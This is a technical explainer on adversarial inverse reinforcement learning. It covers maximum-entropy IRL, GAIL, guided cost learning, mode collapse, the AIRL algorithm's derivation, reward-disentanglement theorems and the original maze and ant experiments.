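# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: how it learns rewards from demonstrations, why it can suffer mode collapse, and whether the adversary can be removed

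## What it means to learn a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a record of behaviour. A reward function scores states, actions or whole outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function that somebody has written and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2017, does IRL by training two models against each other.

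In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to infer what taxi drivers cared about from the routes they took, without asking them. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and split them into about 13,000 trips. The researchers assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors. They described each stretch of road by its type, speed, lanes and turns, then looked for weights on those features that would make the recorded trips look sensible. On trips held back from training, the predicted and actual routes overlapped for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route.

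The main reason to learn a reward, rather than copy what the drivers did at each junction, is that a reward can still guide choices in situations the record does not contain. If the city closes a bridge, a rule such as "turn left here" may be useless, while "a hard left turn counts as about this many extra seconds" still applies, and a route planner can work out the rest. Economists model preferences for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and at a rate that hardly varied, so past purchases alone could not show what a tax cut would do. A model of what car buyers value made it possible to simulate the cut. The approach also works at scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality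 worldwide from a policy built on learned route preferences.

There is a price. IRL has to assume that the behaviour comes from pursuing something, at least roughly. Plain copying needs no such assumption.

### The vocabulary

A *state* $s$ is the situation at a given moment (for the taxi, the road segment it is on and where it is headed), and an *action* $a$ is a choice available there, such as a turn. The *dynamics* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ scores each step, and a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The policy's *expected return* is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$. The *expert* is whoever or whatever produced the demonstrations, skilled or not.

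One more object turns out to be very useful. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, discounted over time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a definition equivalent to

$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,I_t(s,a)\Big],$$

where $I_t(s,a)$ is 1 if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. So two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every such reward, including the expert's unknown true reward. We can therefore define "behaving like the expert" exactly as matching the expert's occupancy measure.

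### Copying, and how it goes wrong

Behavioural cloning is the direct alternative to IRL. It trains the policy by supervised learning on the demonstrations, minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ so that the policy gives high probability to the expert's action in each demonstrated state. In language models, this procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.

However, the policy's actions affect its future inputs. One wrong turn can put the taxi on a street that no driver in the data took, where the policy is more likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard worst case, in which a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can incur an extra cost of up to $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. They also report an example by Kääriäinen in which a model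 predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the model would make one mistake on average if it were always given the correct previous item, but about 29, by the formula they quote, if it were given its own previous prediction.

That is a worst case, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that recent theory has identified settings where the guarantee does not weaken as the horizon grows. Even so, low error on the demonstrations does not by itself show that the policy will do well when it chooses the actions itself.

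One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states that the policy reaches, as the DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues does. This isn't possible with taxi drivers who have only provided their GPS logs and can't be asked. A learned reward is another remedy, because it scores any state, including those the policy reaches by mistake, and the policy can practise there by reinforcement learning. This is *on-policy training*, which means training on behaviour that the current policy has just produced. It requires a simulator or access to the real environment. The scores in unfamiliar states must also be meaningful, which is harder to achieve than it looks.

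### Two ambiguities

The first ambiguity is that many policies fit the same demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \theta^\top f(s,a)$, where $f$ might count miles of motorway and left turns, then any policy whose expected discounted feature totals equal the expert's earns the same expected return as the expert, whatever the true weights $\theta$. For example, if two routes have identical features and one matches the expert's totals, a policy can always take the first, always take the second or mix them in any proportion and still match those totals.

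The second is that many rewards fit the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, as Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2008. Less trivially, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

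without changing which policy is best. This is *reward shaping*. (They used it to speed up learning, by adding hints that cannot mislead.)

For example, take three states A, B and C, where C ends the episode. From A, the agent can move to C directly or through B. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(A)=5$, $\Phi(B)=3$ and $\Phi(C)=0$.

| Step or route | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
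| A → B | 0 | 0 + 2.7 − 5 = −2.3 |
| B → C | 2 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 |
| Return of A → C | 1 | −4 |
| Return of A → B → C | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | −2.3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −3.2 |

The step from B to C has the highest reward in the original version but a negative reward in the shaped one. Yet the detour's return is 0.8 higher than the direct route's in both, because shaping lowers each route's return by exactly $\Phi(A) = 5$. The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Demonstrations of travel from A to C therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, however many we observe.

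Shaping is a harmless source of ambiguity because it doesn't change the best policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other differences between rewards do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reach. Those differences matter when a policy has to act somewhere new.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

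Ziebart and colleagues dealt with the first ambiguity in their 2008 paper by a rule from statistics: among all distributions over paths that match the expert's features, take the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most spread out. It shows no preference among paths beyond what matching the features requires. When actions have certain outcomes, the answer has a simple form. The probability of a path $\zeta$ is

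$$P(\zeta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Big(\sum_{(s,a)\in\zeta} r_\theta(s,a)\Big).$$

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. The *partition function* $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

With chance in the dynamics, the formula needs repair. If one multiplies in the transition probabilities and leaves the rest alone, the model treats lucky outcomes as something the driver can buy. Gleave and Toyer describe a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and ends in a disaster worth −100 the other half, next to a slower path that always arrives. The uncorrected model can predict that a sensible driver takes the shortcut. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*,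 fixed this by measuring entropy only over the choices, each conditioned on what the decision-maker knows at the time. The resulting policy satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\quad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\quad \pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

$Q$ is the value of taking an action and then following $\pi$, and $V$ is the value of a state. These are the usual equations of optimal planning, but with a smoothed maximum over actions, so $\pi$ is called *soft-optimal*. It maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, which makes better actions more probable while keeping worse ones possible. This matters for real data because an ordinary optimal policy typically puts all its probability on one action per state, so a single odd turn by a taxi driver would have probability zero.

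Learning means choosing the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the demonstrations most likely, by maximising the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the expert's behaviour. Behavioural cloning fits much the same quantity. The difference is that here the policy has to be soft-optimal for some reward, so evidence from one junction bears on all the others. The gradient is

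$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For a linear reward, the gradient is the expert drivers' feature totals minus the policy's. If the policy's trips contain more hard left turns than the drivers' trips, the weight on hard left turns goes down. Learning stops when the totals match for every feature.

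The second ambiguity, shaping, remains. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged too. The reward's scale, however, does affect the soft-optimal policy. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves the ordinary best policy unchanged but makes the soft-optimal one choose the best actions with much higher probability.

The second term of the gradient is the hard one to compute. It is an average over the policy that is soft-optimal for the *current* reward, and computing it amounts to computing $Z$. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length; three options at each of twenty junctions give about 3.5 billion paths. On a road map, one can avoid listing them all by working backwards from the destination, state by state. The Pittsburgh model handled over 300,000 road segments this way, though it also considered only reasonably good paths, for speed. This method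 doesn't work for a robot with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics. In that case, computing $Z$ is as hard as solving a full reinforcement-learning problem, and it must be done again after every update of the reward. AIRL belongs to a family of methods that avoid this computation by training a policy alongside the reward and sampling from it.

### Generative adversarial networks and two ways to measure a mismatch

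AIRL borrows its structure from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing artificial samples, such as images, that resemble a data set. A *generator* produces samples. A *discriminator*, which is a classifier, receives real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates: the discriminator improves at telling the two apart, then the generator improves at fooling it. If the data contain a sample $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the generator produces it with probability $q(x)$, the best possible discriminator is

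$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The optimal discriminator assigns 0.75 to a trip that makes up 30% of the data and 10% of the generator's output. Since $D^*/(1-D^*) = p/q$, its output can be used to calculate how under-produced each sample is, so it can be used as a source of reward. Against such a discriminator, the generator does best exactly when $q=p$ and $D^*$ is one half everywhere. This result assumes that the discriminator can represent any function and is always at its optimum, but in actual training both models keep changing.

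When $q$ cannot equal $p$, it matters how one measures the gap. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes in two directions. With $p$ for the expert and $q$ for the policy,

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Forward KL averages over the expert's behaviour, so it penalises the policy for failing to do things the expert does. Behavioural cloning minimises a forward KL between the expert's action probabilities and the policy's, in the states the expert visits. Reverse KL averages over the policy's behaviour, so it penalises the policy for doing things the expert does not. In traffic simulation, *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes a reverse-KL objective as one that penalises generated traffic that is unlikely under the recorded data.

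Suppose drivers take a motorway on 49.5% of trips, a riverside road on another 49.5% and a slow back street on 1%. Two imperfect policies compare as follows, using natural logarithms.

| Policy (motorway / riverside / back street) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad: 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL prefers the broad policy, back street and all. Reverse KL prefers the one that has nearly abandoned the riverside road.

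### Mode collapse and mode cycling

The narrow policy in the table is a mild case of *mode collapse*, in which a policy produces only a small part of the range of behaviour in the demonstrations. A mode here is one distinct way of doing the task, such as one of the routes. Mode collapse is always relative to the demonstrations, so if every driver had taken the motorway, a policy that only took the motorway would not be missing any modes.

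*Mode cycling* is a form of mode collapse in which the policy keeps switching from one mode to another. The policy settles on the motorway until the discriminator learns to label motorway trips as probably generated by the policy. It then switches to the riverside road until the discriminator learns to label those trips the same way, and then it goes back to the motorway. At any one moment the policy looks collapsed, although over the whole run it may have taken every route the drivers used.

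A policy can collapse or cycle and still perform well. A taxi policy that always takes the motorway may reach the destination every time and earn as much reward as the drivers did, while one that chooses Pittsburgh streets at random may take many different routes and never arrive. Average return therefore cannot detect collapse. To detect it, researchers have to compare the policy's routes with the drivers' routes, and to catch cycling they have to repeat the comparison at several points in training.

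## How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning works

AIRL replaces the exact partition function $Z$ with samples from a policy that it trains alongside the reward. Researchers developed this design in steps during 2016 and 2017, and its parts are easiest to understand in roughly the order they appeared.

### Estimating the partition function from samples

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, wanted a robot arm to learn from human demonstrations without knowing its dynamics in advance. They drew paths $\tau$ from a distribution $q$ and divided each path's exponentiated reward by the probability with which $q$ produces that path:

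$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right],\qquad R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t).$$

(They worked with costs, which are rewards with the opposite sign.) This is importance sampling. With enough samples, the average is accurate for any $q$ that gives every path some probability, but a poor choice of $q$ makes small samples very misleading. Suppose there are only two paths, with exponentiated rewards of 8 and 2, so $Z=10$.

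| Probability that $q$ draws route 1 / route 2 | Estimate of $Z$ from one draw of route 1 | Estimate from one draw of route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 16 | 4 |
| 80% / 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% / 99% | 800 | 2.02 |

All three samplers average 10 in the long run, but the last one gives an estimate of about 2 in nearly every small sample because it almost never draws the route that contributes most. The 80/20 sampler gives 10 every time because it draws routes in proportion to their exponentiated reward. The maximum-entropy model distributes paths the same way, so the best sampler is the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which is also the policy we want to learn.

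Guided cost learning therefore alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy. The robot runs its current policy and stores the resulting paths. The algorithm updates the reward using the demonstrations and all the stored paths, then improves the policy a little on the new reward, with a bonus for entropy. It never has to solve the reinforcement-learning problem completely before changing the reward. Finn and her co-authors also found that, with small batches, they had to include demonstrations in the samples used to estimate $Z$. Otherwise the reward could assign ever higher scores to the demonstrations without raising the estimate of $Z$, and the objective frequently became unbounded.

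"Guided Cost Learning" tested its method on a PR2 robot with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, which people gave by guiding the robot's arm. In one task the robot had to place a plate in a dish rack, and in the other it had to pour almonds from one cup into another. A hand-written cost function for the plate task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded on every plate trial and 84.7% of the pouring trials, while an earlier method that didn't adapt its sampler succeeded on 0% and 10%, respectively.

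In the pouring task, a new policy optimised on the learned cost for a new cup position succeeded only 34% of the time. The 84.7% success rate came from policies trained at the new position while the cost was still being learned. Finn and colleagues concluded that on complex tasks the learned cost tended to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one could keep the policy and discard the cost. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere.

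### The same algorithm as a generative adversarial network

Later that year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a GAN with an unusual discriminator. A standard discriminator has to learn its best output, $p/(p+q)$ with $p$ for the data and $q$ for the generator, from examples alone. But if the generator is a policy, one can compute the probability of each of its choices, so half of the formula is already known. The researchers filled it in and left only the data's side to learn:

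$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R_\theta(\tau))+q(\tau)}.$$

Here $D_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that a whole trajectory $\tau$ came from the expert. Training the discriminator as an ordinary classifier fits a reward. The proof has three parts. First, the value of $Z$ that minimises the classifier's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. Second, with that $Z$, the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy IRL loss. Third, the generator's loss equals the expected cost minus the policy's entropy, up to a constant, which is the policy's objective in guided cost learning.

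In a standard GAN, the best discriminator changes whenever the generator does. In this design, the best reward satisfies $\exp(R_\theta)/Z = p$, which doesn't depend on $q$, so it stays the same as the policy changes. Finn and colleagues suggested that this might make training considerably more stable, but they ran no experiments to test it.

If the policy's probabilities can be computed, one could maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations directly, as behavioural cloning does. They argued for adversarial training when the model is too limited to represent all the data. Maximum likelihood makes such a model spread over every mode and the implausible regions between them, while an adversarially trained generator fills in as many modes as it can and avoids those regions. They accepted lower diversity in exchange for realistic samples.

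### Generative adversarial imitation learning

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why one should learn a reward at all if the aim is to imitate. Their method, GAIL, rests on a result about occupancy measures. Consider finding the highest-entropy policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's at every state-action pair. Each equality is a constraint with its own Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the highest achievable entropy would change if the constraint were relaxed slightly. Ho and Ermon showed that the costs recovered by unregularised maximum-entropy IRL are exactly these multipliers. Reinforcement learning on those costs then returns a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure, so one can match it directly instead of learning a reward first.

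Exact matching is a bad idea with a finite data set, however. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, so a policy that matched the record exactly could never visit them. Ho and Ermon replaced the constraints with a smooth penalty, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both occupancy measures with their average. Up to a constant, this divergence is also the best score a discriminator can achieve at telling the two apart. If $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, the objective is

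$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets its weight. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which makes no difference to the method.) Training alternates between a gradient step for the discriminator and a step of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the policy. TRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move at once.

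The discriminator classifies single steps rather than whole paths, as in the trajectory version. The GAIL experiments covered nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder physics-based tasks. On a simulated 3D humanoid it matched the expert at every data-set size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning used the demonstrations more efficiently on one task, Reacher. Cloning also needs no interaction with the environment, whereas GAIL needed about as much as TRPO did to train the expert from the true reward.

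GAIL can't provide a reward function. Its discriminator is useful during training because it detects the remaining difference between the expert and the policy. If training succeeds, the policy's occupancy measure equals the expert's, and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no reward function can be extracted from it for this reason. A taxi policy trained from scratch on such a discriminator would receive the same reward for a hard left turn as for driving on a clear motorway.

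### The AIRL algorithm, line by line

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two designs. Their discriminator judges single steps, as GAIL's does, and has the policy's probability filled in, as in the trajectory version:

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi},\qquad\text{with } f=f_\theta(s,a)\ \text{ and }\ \pi=\pi(a\mid s).$$

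The function $f_\theta$ is the part that learns, typically a neural network. The policy supplies $\pi(a\mid s)$ as a number. There is no separate $Z$, because $f_\theta$ can absorb it. Gleave and Toyer accordingly describe AIRL as a state-centric approximation to maximum-entropy IRL. Fu, Luo and Levine set out the training procedure as their Algorithm 1, which has eight lines:

1. Obtain the expert's trajectories. The algorithm never asks the expert for more.
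2. Initialise the policy $\pi$ and the discriminator $D$.
3. Begin a loop of $N$ rounds.
4. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories. This makes AIRL an on-policy method.
5. Train $D$ by logistic regression to separate the expert's steps from the policy's. Only $f$ changes here, since $\pi(a\mid s)$ is an input.
6. Set the reward for each step to $\log D-\log(1-D)$.
7. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Fu and colleagues used TRPO for their continuous control tasks.
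8. End the loop.

In the experiments, the researchers also used samples from the previous 20 rounds in line 5 as examples of non-expert behaviour. A reward trained only against the latest policy can lose the signal it gave an earlier one, which makes it hard to train a new policy on that reward from scratch. The older samples were meant to reduce this problem.

In their background section, Fu and colleagues reverse the sign of the difference in line 6, printing it as $\log(1-D)-\log D$. A policy that maximised that quantity would learn behaviour that the discriminator easily identifies as fake. Their Algorithm 1 and appendix derivation have the correct sign, as does the restatement by Yu and colleagues.

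### Why the policy's reward includes an entropy bonus

Dividing $D$ by $1-D$ cancels the shared denominator and leaves $\exp(f)/\pi(a\mid s)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=f_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The first term is the learned reward. The second is large when the policy takes an action that it rarely takes, and its average over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy. Added up over a trajectory, the policy's objective is therefore

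$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t f_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

which is return plus entropy, with $f_\theta$ as the reward. This is the objective that defines a soft-optimal policy. Nobody has to add the entropy bonus by hand, because the discriminator's formula already contains it. (In practice, Fu and colleagues also set an explicit entropy weight for several tasks.)

### Why the discriminator learns a maximum-entropy reward

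It remains to show that line 5 fits $f$ in the way that maximum-entropy IRL would. Treat $\pi$ as fixed and differentiate the two logarithms in the classifier's objective:

$$\nabla_\theta\log D=(1-D)\,\nabla_\theta f,\qquad \nabla_\theta\log(1-D)=-D\,\nabla_\theta f.$$

The direction in which logistic regression moves the parameters at each time step is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[(1-D)\,\nabla_\theta f\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D\,\nabla_\theta f\big].$$

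The update raises $f$ on the expert's steps and lowers it on the policy's, with most weight on steps that the discriminator misjudges. The maximum-entropy gradient has the same form without the weights. To connect the two exactly, let $\mu$ be an equal mixture of expert and policy steps. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla_\theta f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\exp(f)}{\tfrac12\exp(f)+\tfrac12\pi(a\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta f\right].$$

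If we multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by how often the policy visits state $s$, the top becomes an estimate of how often the soft-optimal policy for $f$ would take this step. The bottom becomes an estimate of how often the mixture contains the step. The fraction is the importance weight from guided cost learning, applied to single steps. If both estimates are accurate, the second term equals the average of $\nabla_\theta f$ under the soft-optimal policy, as the maximum-entropy gradient requires.

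The estimates are accurate only under certain conditions. Fu and colleagues assume that the policy has already maximised its objective for the current $f$. Strictly, $\exp(f)$ must also sum to one over the actions in each state and be a good estimate of the expert's action probabilities. All these conditions hold at the solution, where $D$ is one half everywhere. The first version of the gradient then reduces to half the difference between the expert's average and the policy's, which is the maximum-entropy gradient apart from a constant factor. Earlier in training the match is approximate, because the policy takes only a limited step each round. The derivation shows that the correct solution is a fixed point of AIRL's alternating updates, but doesn't prove that they will converge to it.

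### One state, worked by hand

Suppose there is a single state with two actions, which the expert chooses with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The policy starts at 0.5 for each action, and the discriminator reaches its optimum in each round.

For the first action, $D = 0.7/(0.7+0.5)\approx 0.583$, and for the second, $D=0.3/(0.3+0.5)=0.375$. The rewards are $\log(0.583/0.417)\approx 0.34$ and $\log(0.375/0.625)\approx -0.51$. Multiplying $D/(1-D)$ by the policy's probability recovers $\exp(f)$, which is $1.4\times 0.5=0.7$ for the first action and $0.6\times 0.5=0.3$ for the second. These are the expert's probabilities, although the policy still gives each action a probability of 0.5. The table shows the policy as it learns to match the expert.

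| Policy | $D$ | Reward, $f-\log\pi$ | $\exp(f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.583 / 0.375 | 0.34 / −0.51 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.538 / 0.429 | 0.15 / −0.29 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.3 |

GAIL's discriminator would go through the same values of $D$ and end at 0.5 for both actions, retaining no information about the expert's preference. AIRL's discriminator also ends at 0.5, but its $f$ retains the preference. This is the whole benefit of supplying the policy's probability to the discriminator. The fixed target in the last column also makes it possible to read AIRL as a method without a true adversary, an argument discussed in a later section.

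The rewards in the third column are valid only near the policy that produced them. Fully maximising 0.34 and −0.51 as fixed rewards would lead to a policy that chooses the first action every time. Recalculated for that policy, the first action's reward is $\log 0.7-\log 1\approx-0.36$, which is lower than the reward of zero for matching the expert. The algorithm therefore depends on small policy changes between reward updates.

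In this example, the reward averaged over the policy's own actions is minus the reverse KL divergence between policy and expert. The next section examines how this affects the range of behaviour. The reward-learning side of the method originates instead in a forward KL. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that maximum-entropy IRL, from which Fu and colleagues derived AIRL, minimises a forward KL to the expert's distribution.

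### Separating the reward from the dynamics

In the example, $f$ converged to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, and the same happens with many states. For a soft-optimal expert, this logarithm is the *advantage*, $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which measures how good an action is compared with the value of the state. So at the optimum, $f$ is the expert's advantage function.

The advantage is a valid reward, since maximising it reproduces the expert's policy. But it transfers poorly to environments with different dynamics, because it depends on the consequences each action had in the training environment. For example, a taxi's advantage function would give a high score to turning left at a certain corner because the turn led to a bridge, and it would still do so after the bridge had closed. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *entangled* with the dynamics.

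They give an example with three states, S, A and B, and a discount of 1. From S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B, and both A and B lead only back to S. The true reward is +1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best policy always takes $a$. Shaping can move this reward one step earlier, giving +1 for taking $a$ in S, −1 for taking $b$ in S and 0 for returning, without changing the best policy. If the transitions are then swapped, so that $a$ leads to B and $b$ leads to A, a policy trained on the true reward switches to $b$, but a policy trained on the shaped reward still takes $a$, because that reward gives +1 for $a$ wherever it leads, and so it gets a true reward of −1 on every loop.

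AIRL's remedy is to split $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f_{\theta,\phi}(s,a,s')=g_\theta(s)+\gamma h_\phi(s')-h_\phi(s).$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the reward to keep, and $h_\phi$ is a potential of the kind used in reward shaping. To classify well, the discriminator needs to approximate the advantage, and this form lets it do so without $g$ itself having to approximate the advantage. If the true reward $r(s)$ depends only on the state and each action has one certain outcome, the advantage is $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which has the same form. Fu and colleagues prove that, under one further condition on the dynamics, an optimal discriminator must have $g=r$ and $h=V$, each up to a constant. After training, one discards $h$ and trains new policies on $g$.

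Besides the split, the method needs $g$ to be a reward that depends only on the state. If $g$ could also depend on the action, it could represent the advantage by itself while $h$ stayed at zero, and the discriminator would be just as accurate. A state-only $g$ cannot do this because it cannot favour one action over another in the same state.

### What the theorems guarantee

Two theorems support this choice. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under each of those dynamics. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward is state-only and that the training dynamics satisfy a condition called decomposability. If IRL then finds a state-only reward that produces the optimal policy in training, that reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. By Theorem 5.2, a reward must be state-only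 to be disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The three-state example proves this by showing how a reward that depends on actions can fail when the roads change.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 is short. If the learned reward $r'$ and the true reward $r$ have the same soft-optimal policy, their $Q$ functions can differ only by some function $u$ of the state. Substituting this into the planning equations gives

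$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s')]-u(s).$$

So $r'$ is a shaped version of $r$. But neither $r'(s)$ nor $r(s)$ depends on the action, so the expected value of $u$ in the next state can't either. If each action has only one possible outcome, all states reachable in one step from $s$ must share the same value of $u$. If these equalities link every state, $u$ is constant and $r'$ equals $r$ plus a constant. Adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, at least where the policy can't affect how long an episode lasts.

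The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The condition holds, for example, if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is, because each state then leads both to itself and to its neighbours.

The three-state circuit shows how a state-only reward can fail to transfer when the condition does not hold. A and B are linked, because S leads to both, but nothing leads to both S and A. The true reward, written as a function of the state, is 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. A different state-only reward gives +1 in S, 0 in A and −2 in B. Because the agent always alternates between S and one of the other states, it earns 1 for a circuit through A and −1 for a circuit through B under either reward, so demonstrations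 cannot distinguish the two rewards. If a new environment lets the agent wait in S, waiting earns 1 per step under the second reward, which is better than going round through A for 1 every two steps. Under the true reward, waiting earns nothing.

These results assume that the discriminator is optimal and that the true reward depends only on the state. They don't bound how far a partly trained reward can be from disentangled. Researchers have since questioned how much reward recovery the results support in practice, as a later section discusses.

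### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested reward recovery on small problems with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in state 0, and the agent always began in state 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but it recovered a shaped version of the true reward when the learned reward could also depend on the action.

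Two larger tests changed the dynamics between training and testing. In the first, a point moving in two dimensions had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right at test time. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to run forwards, and the researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs. In each case they learned a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one. They compared this policy with a GAIL policy transferred without further training, and with a policy trained on the true reward. They also built the trajectory-based GAN of Finn, Christiano and colleagues, apparently for the first time. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

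| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Trajectory-based GAN, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-based GAN, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward encouraged the agent to repeat the path from training, which the wall now blocked. The ant with the state-only reward found a new way to move, which Fu and colleagues describe on their project page as turning round and crawling backwards. The learned reward still encouraged forward movement, but the ant scored well under half of what the true reward achieved.

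The comparison with GAIL is the most striking in the table but the least informative about rewards, because the AIRL policy could practise in the new environment and the GAIL policy couldn't. It is fairer to compare the two versions of AIRL, which both trained a new policy after the change. On the ant, the version whose reward depended only on the state scored 130.3, while the version whose reward could also depend on the action scored −41.4. This supports the theorems' main practical advice, which is to learn a reward that depends only on the state.

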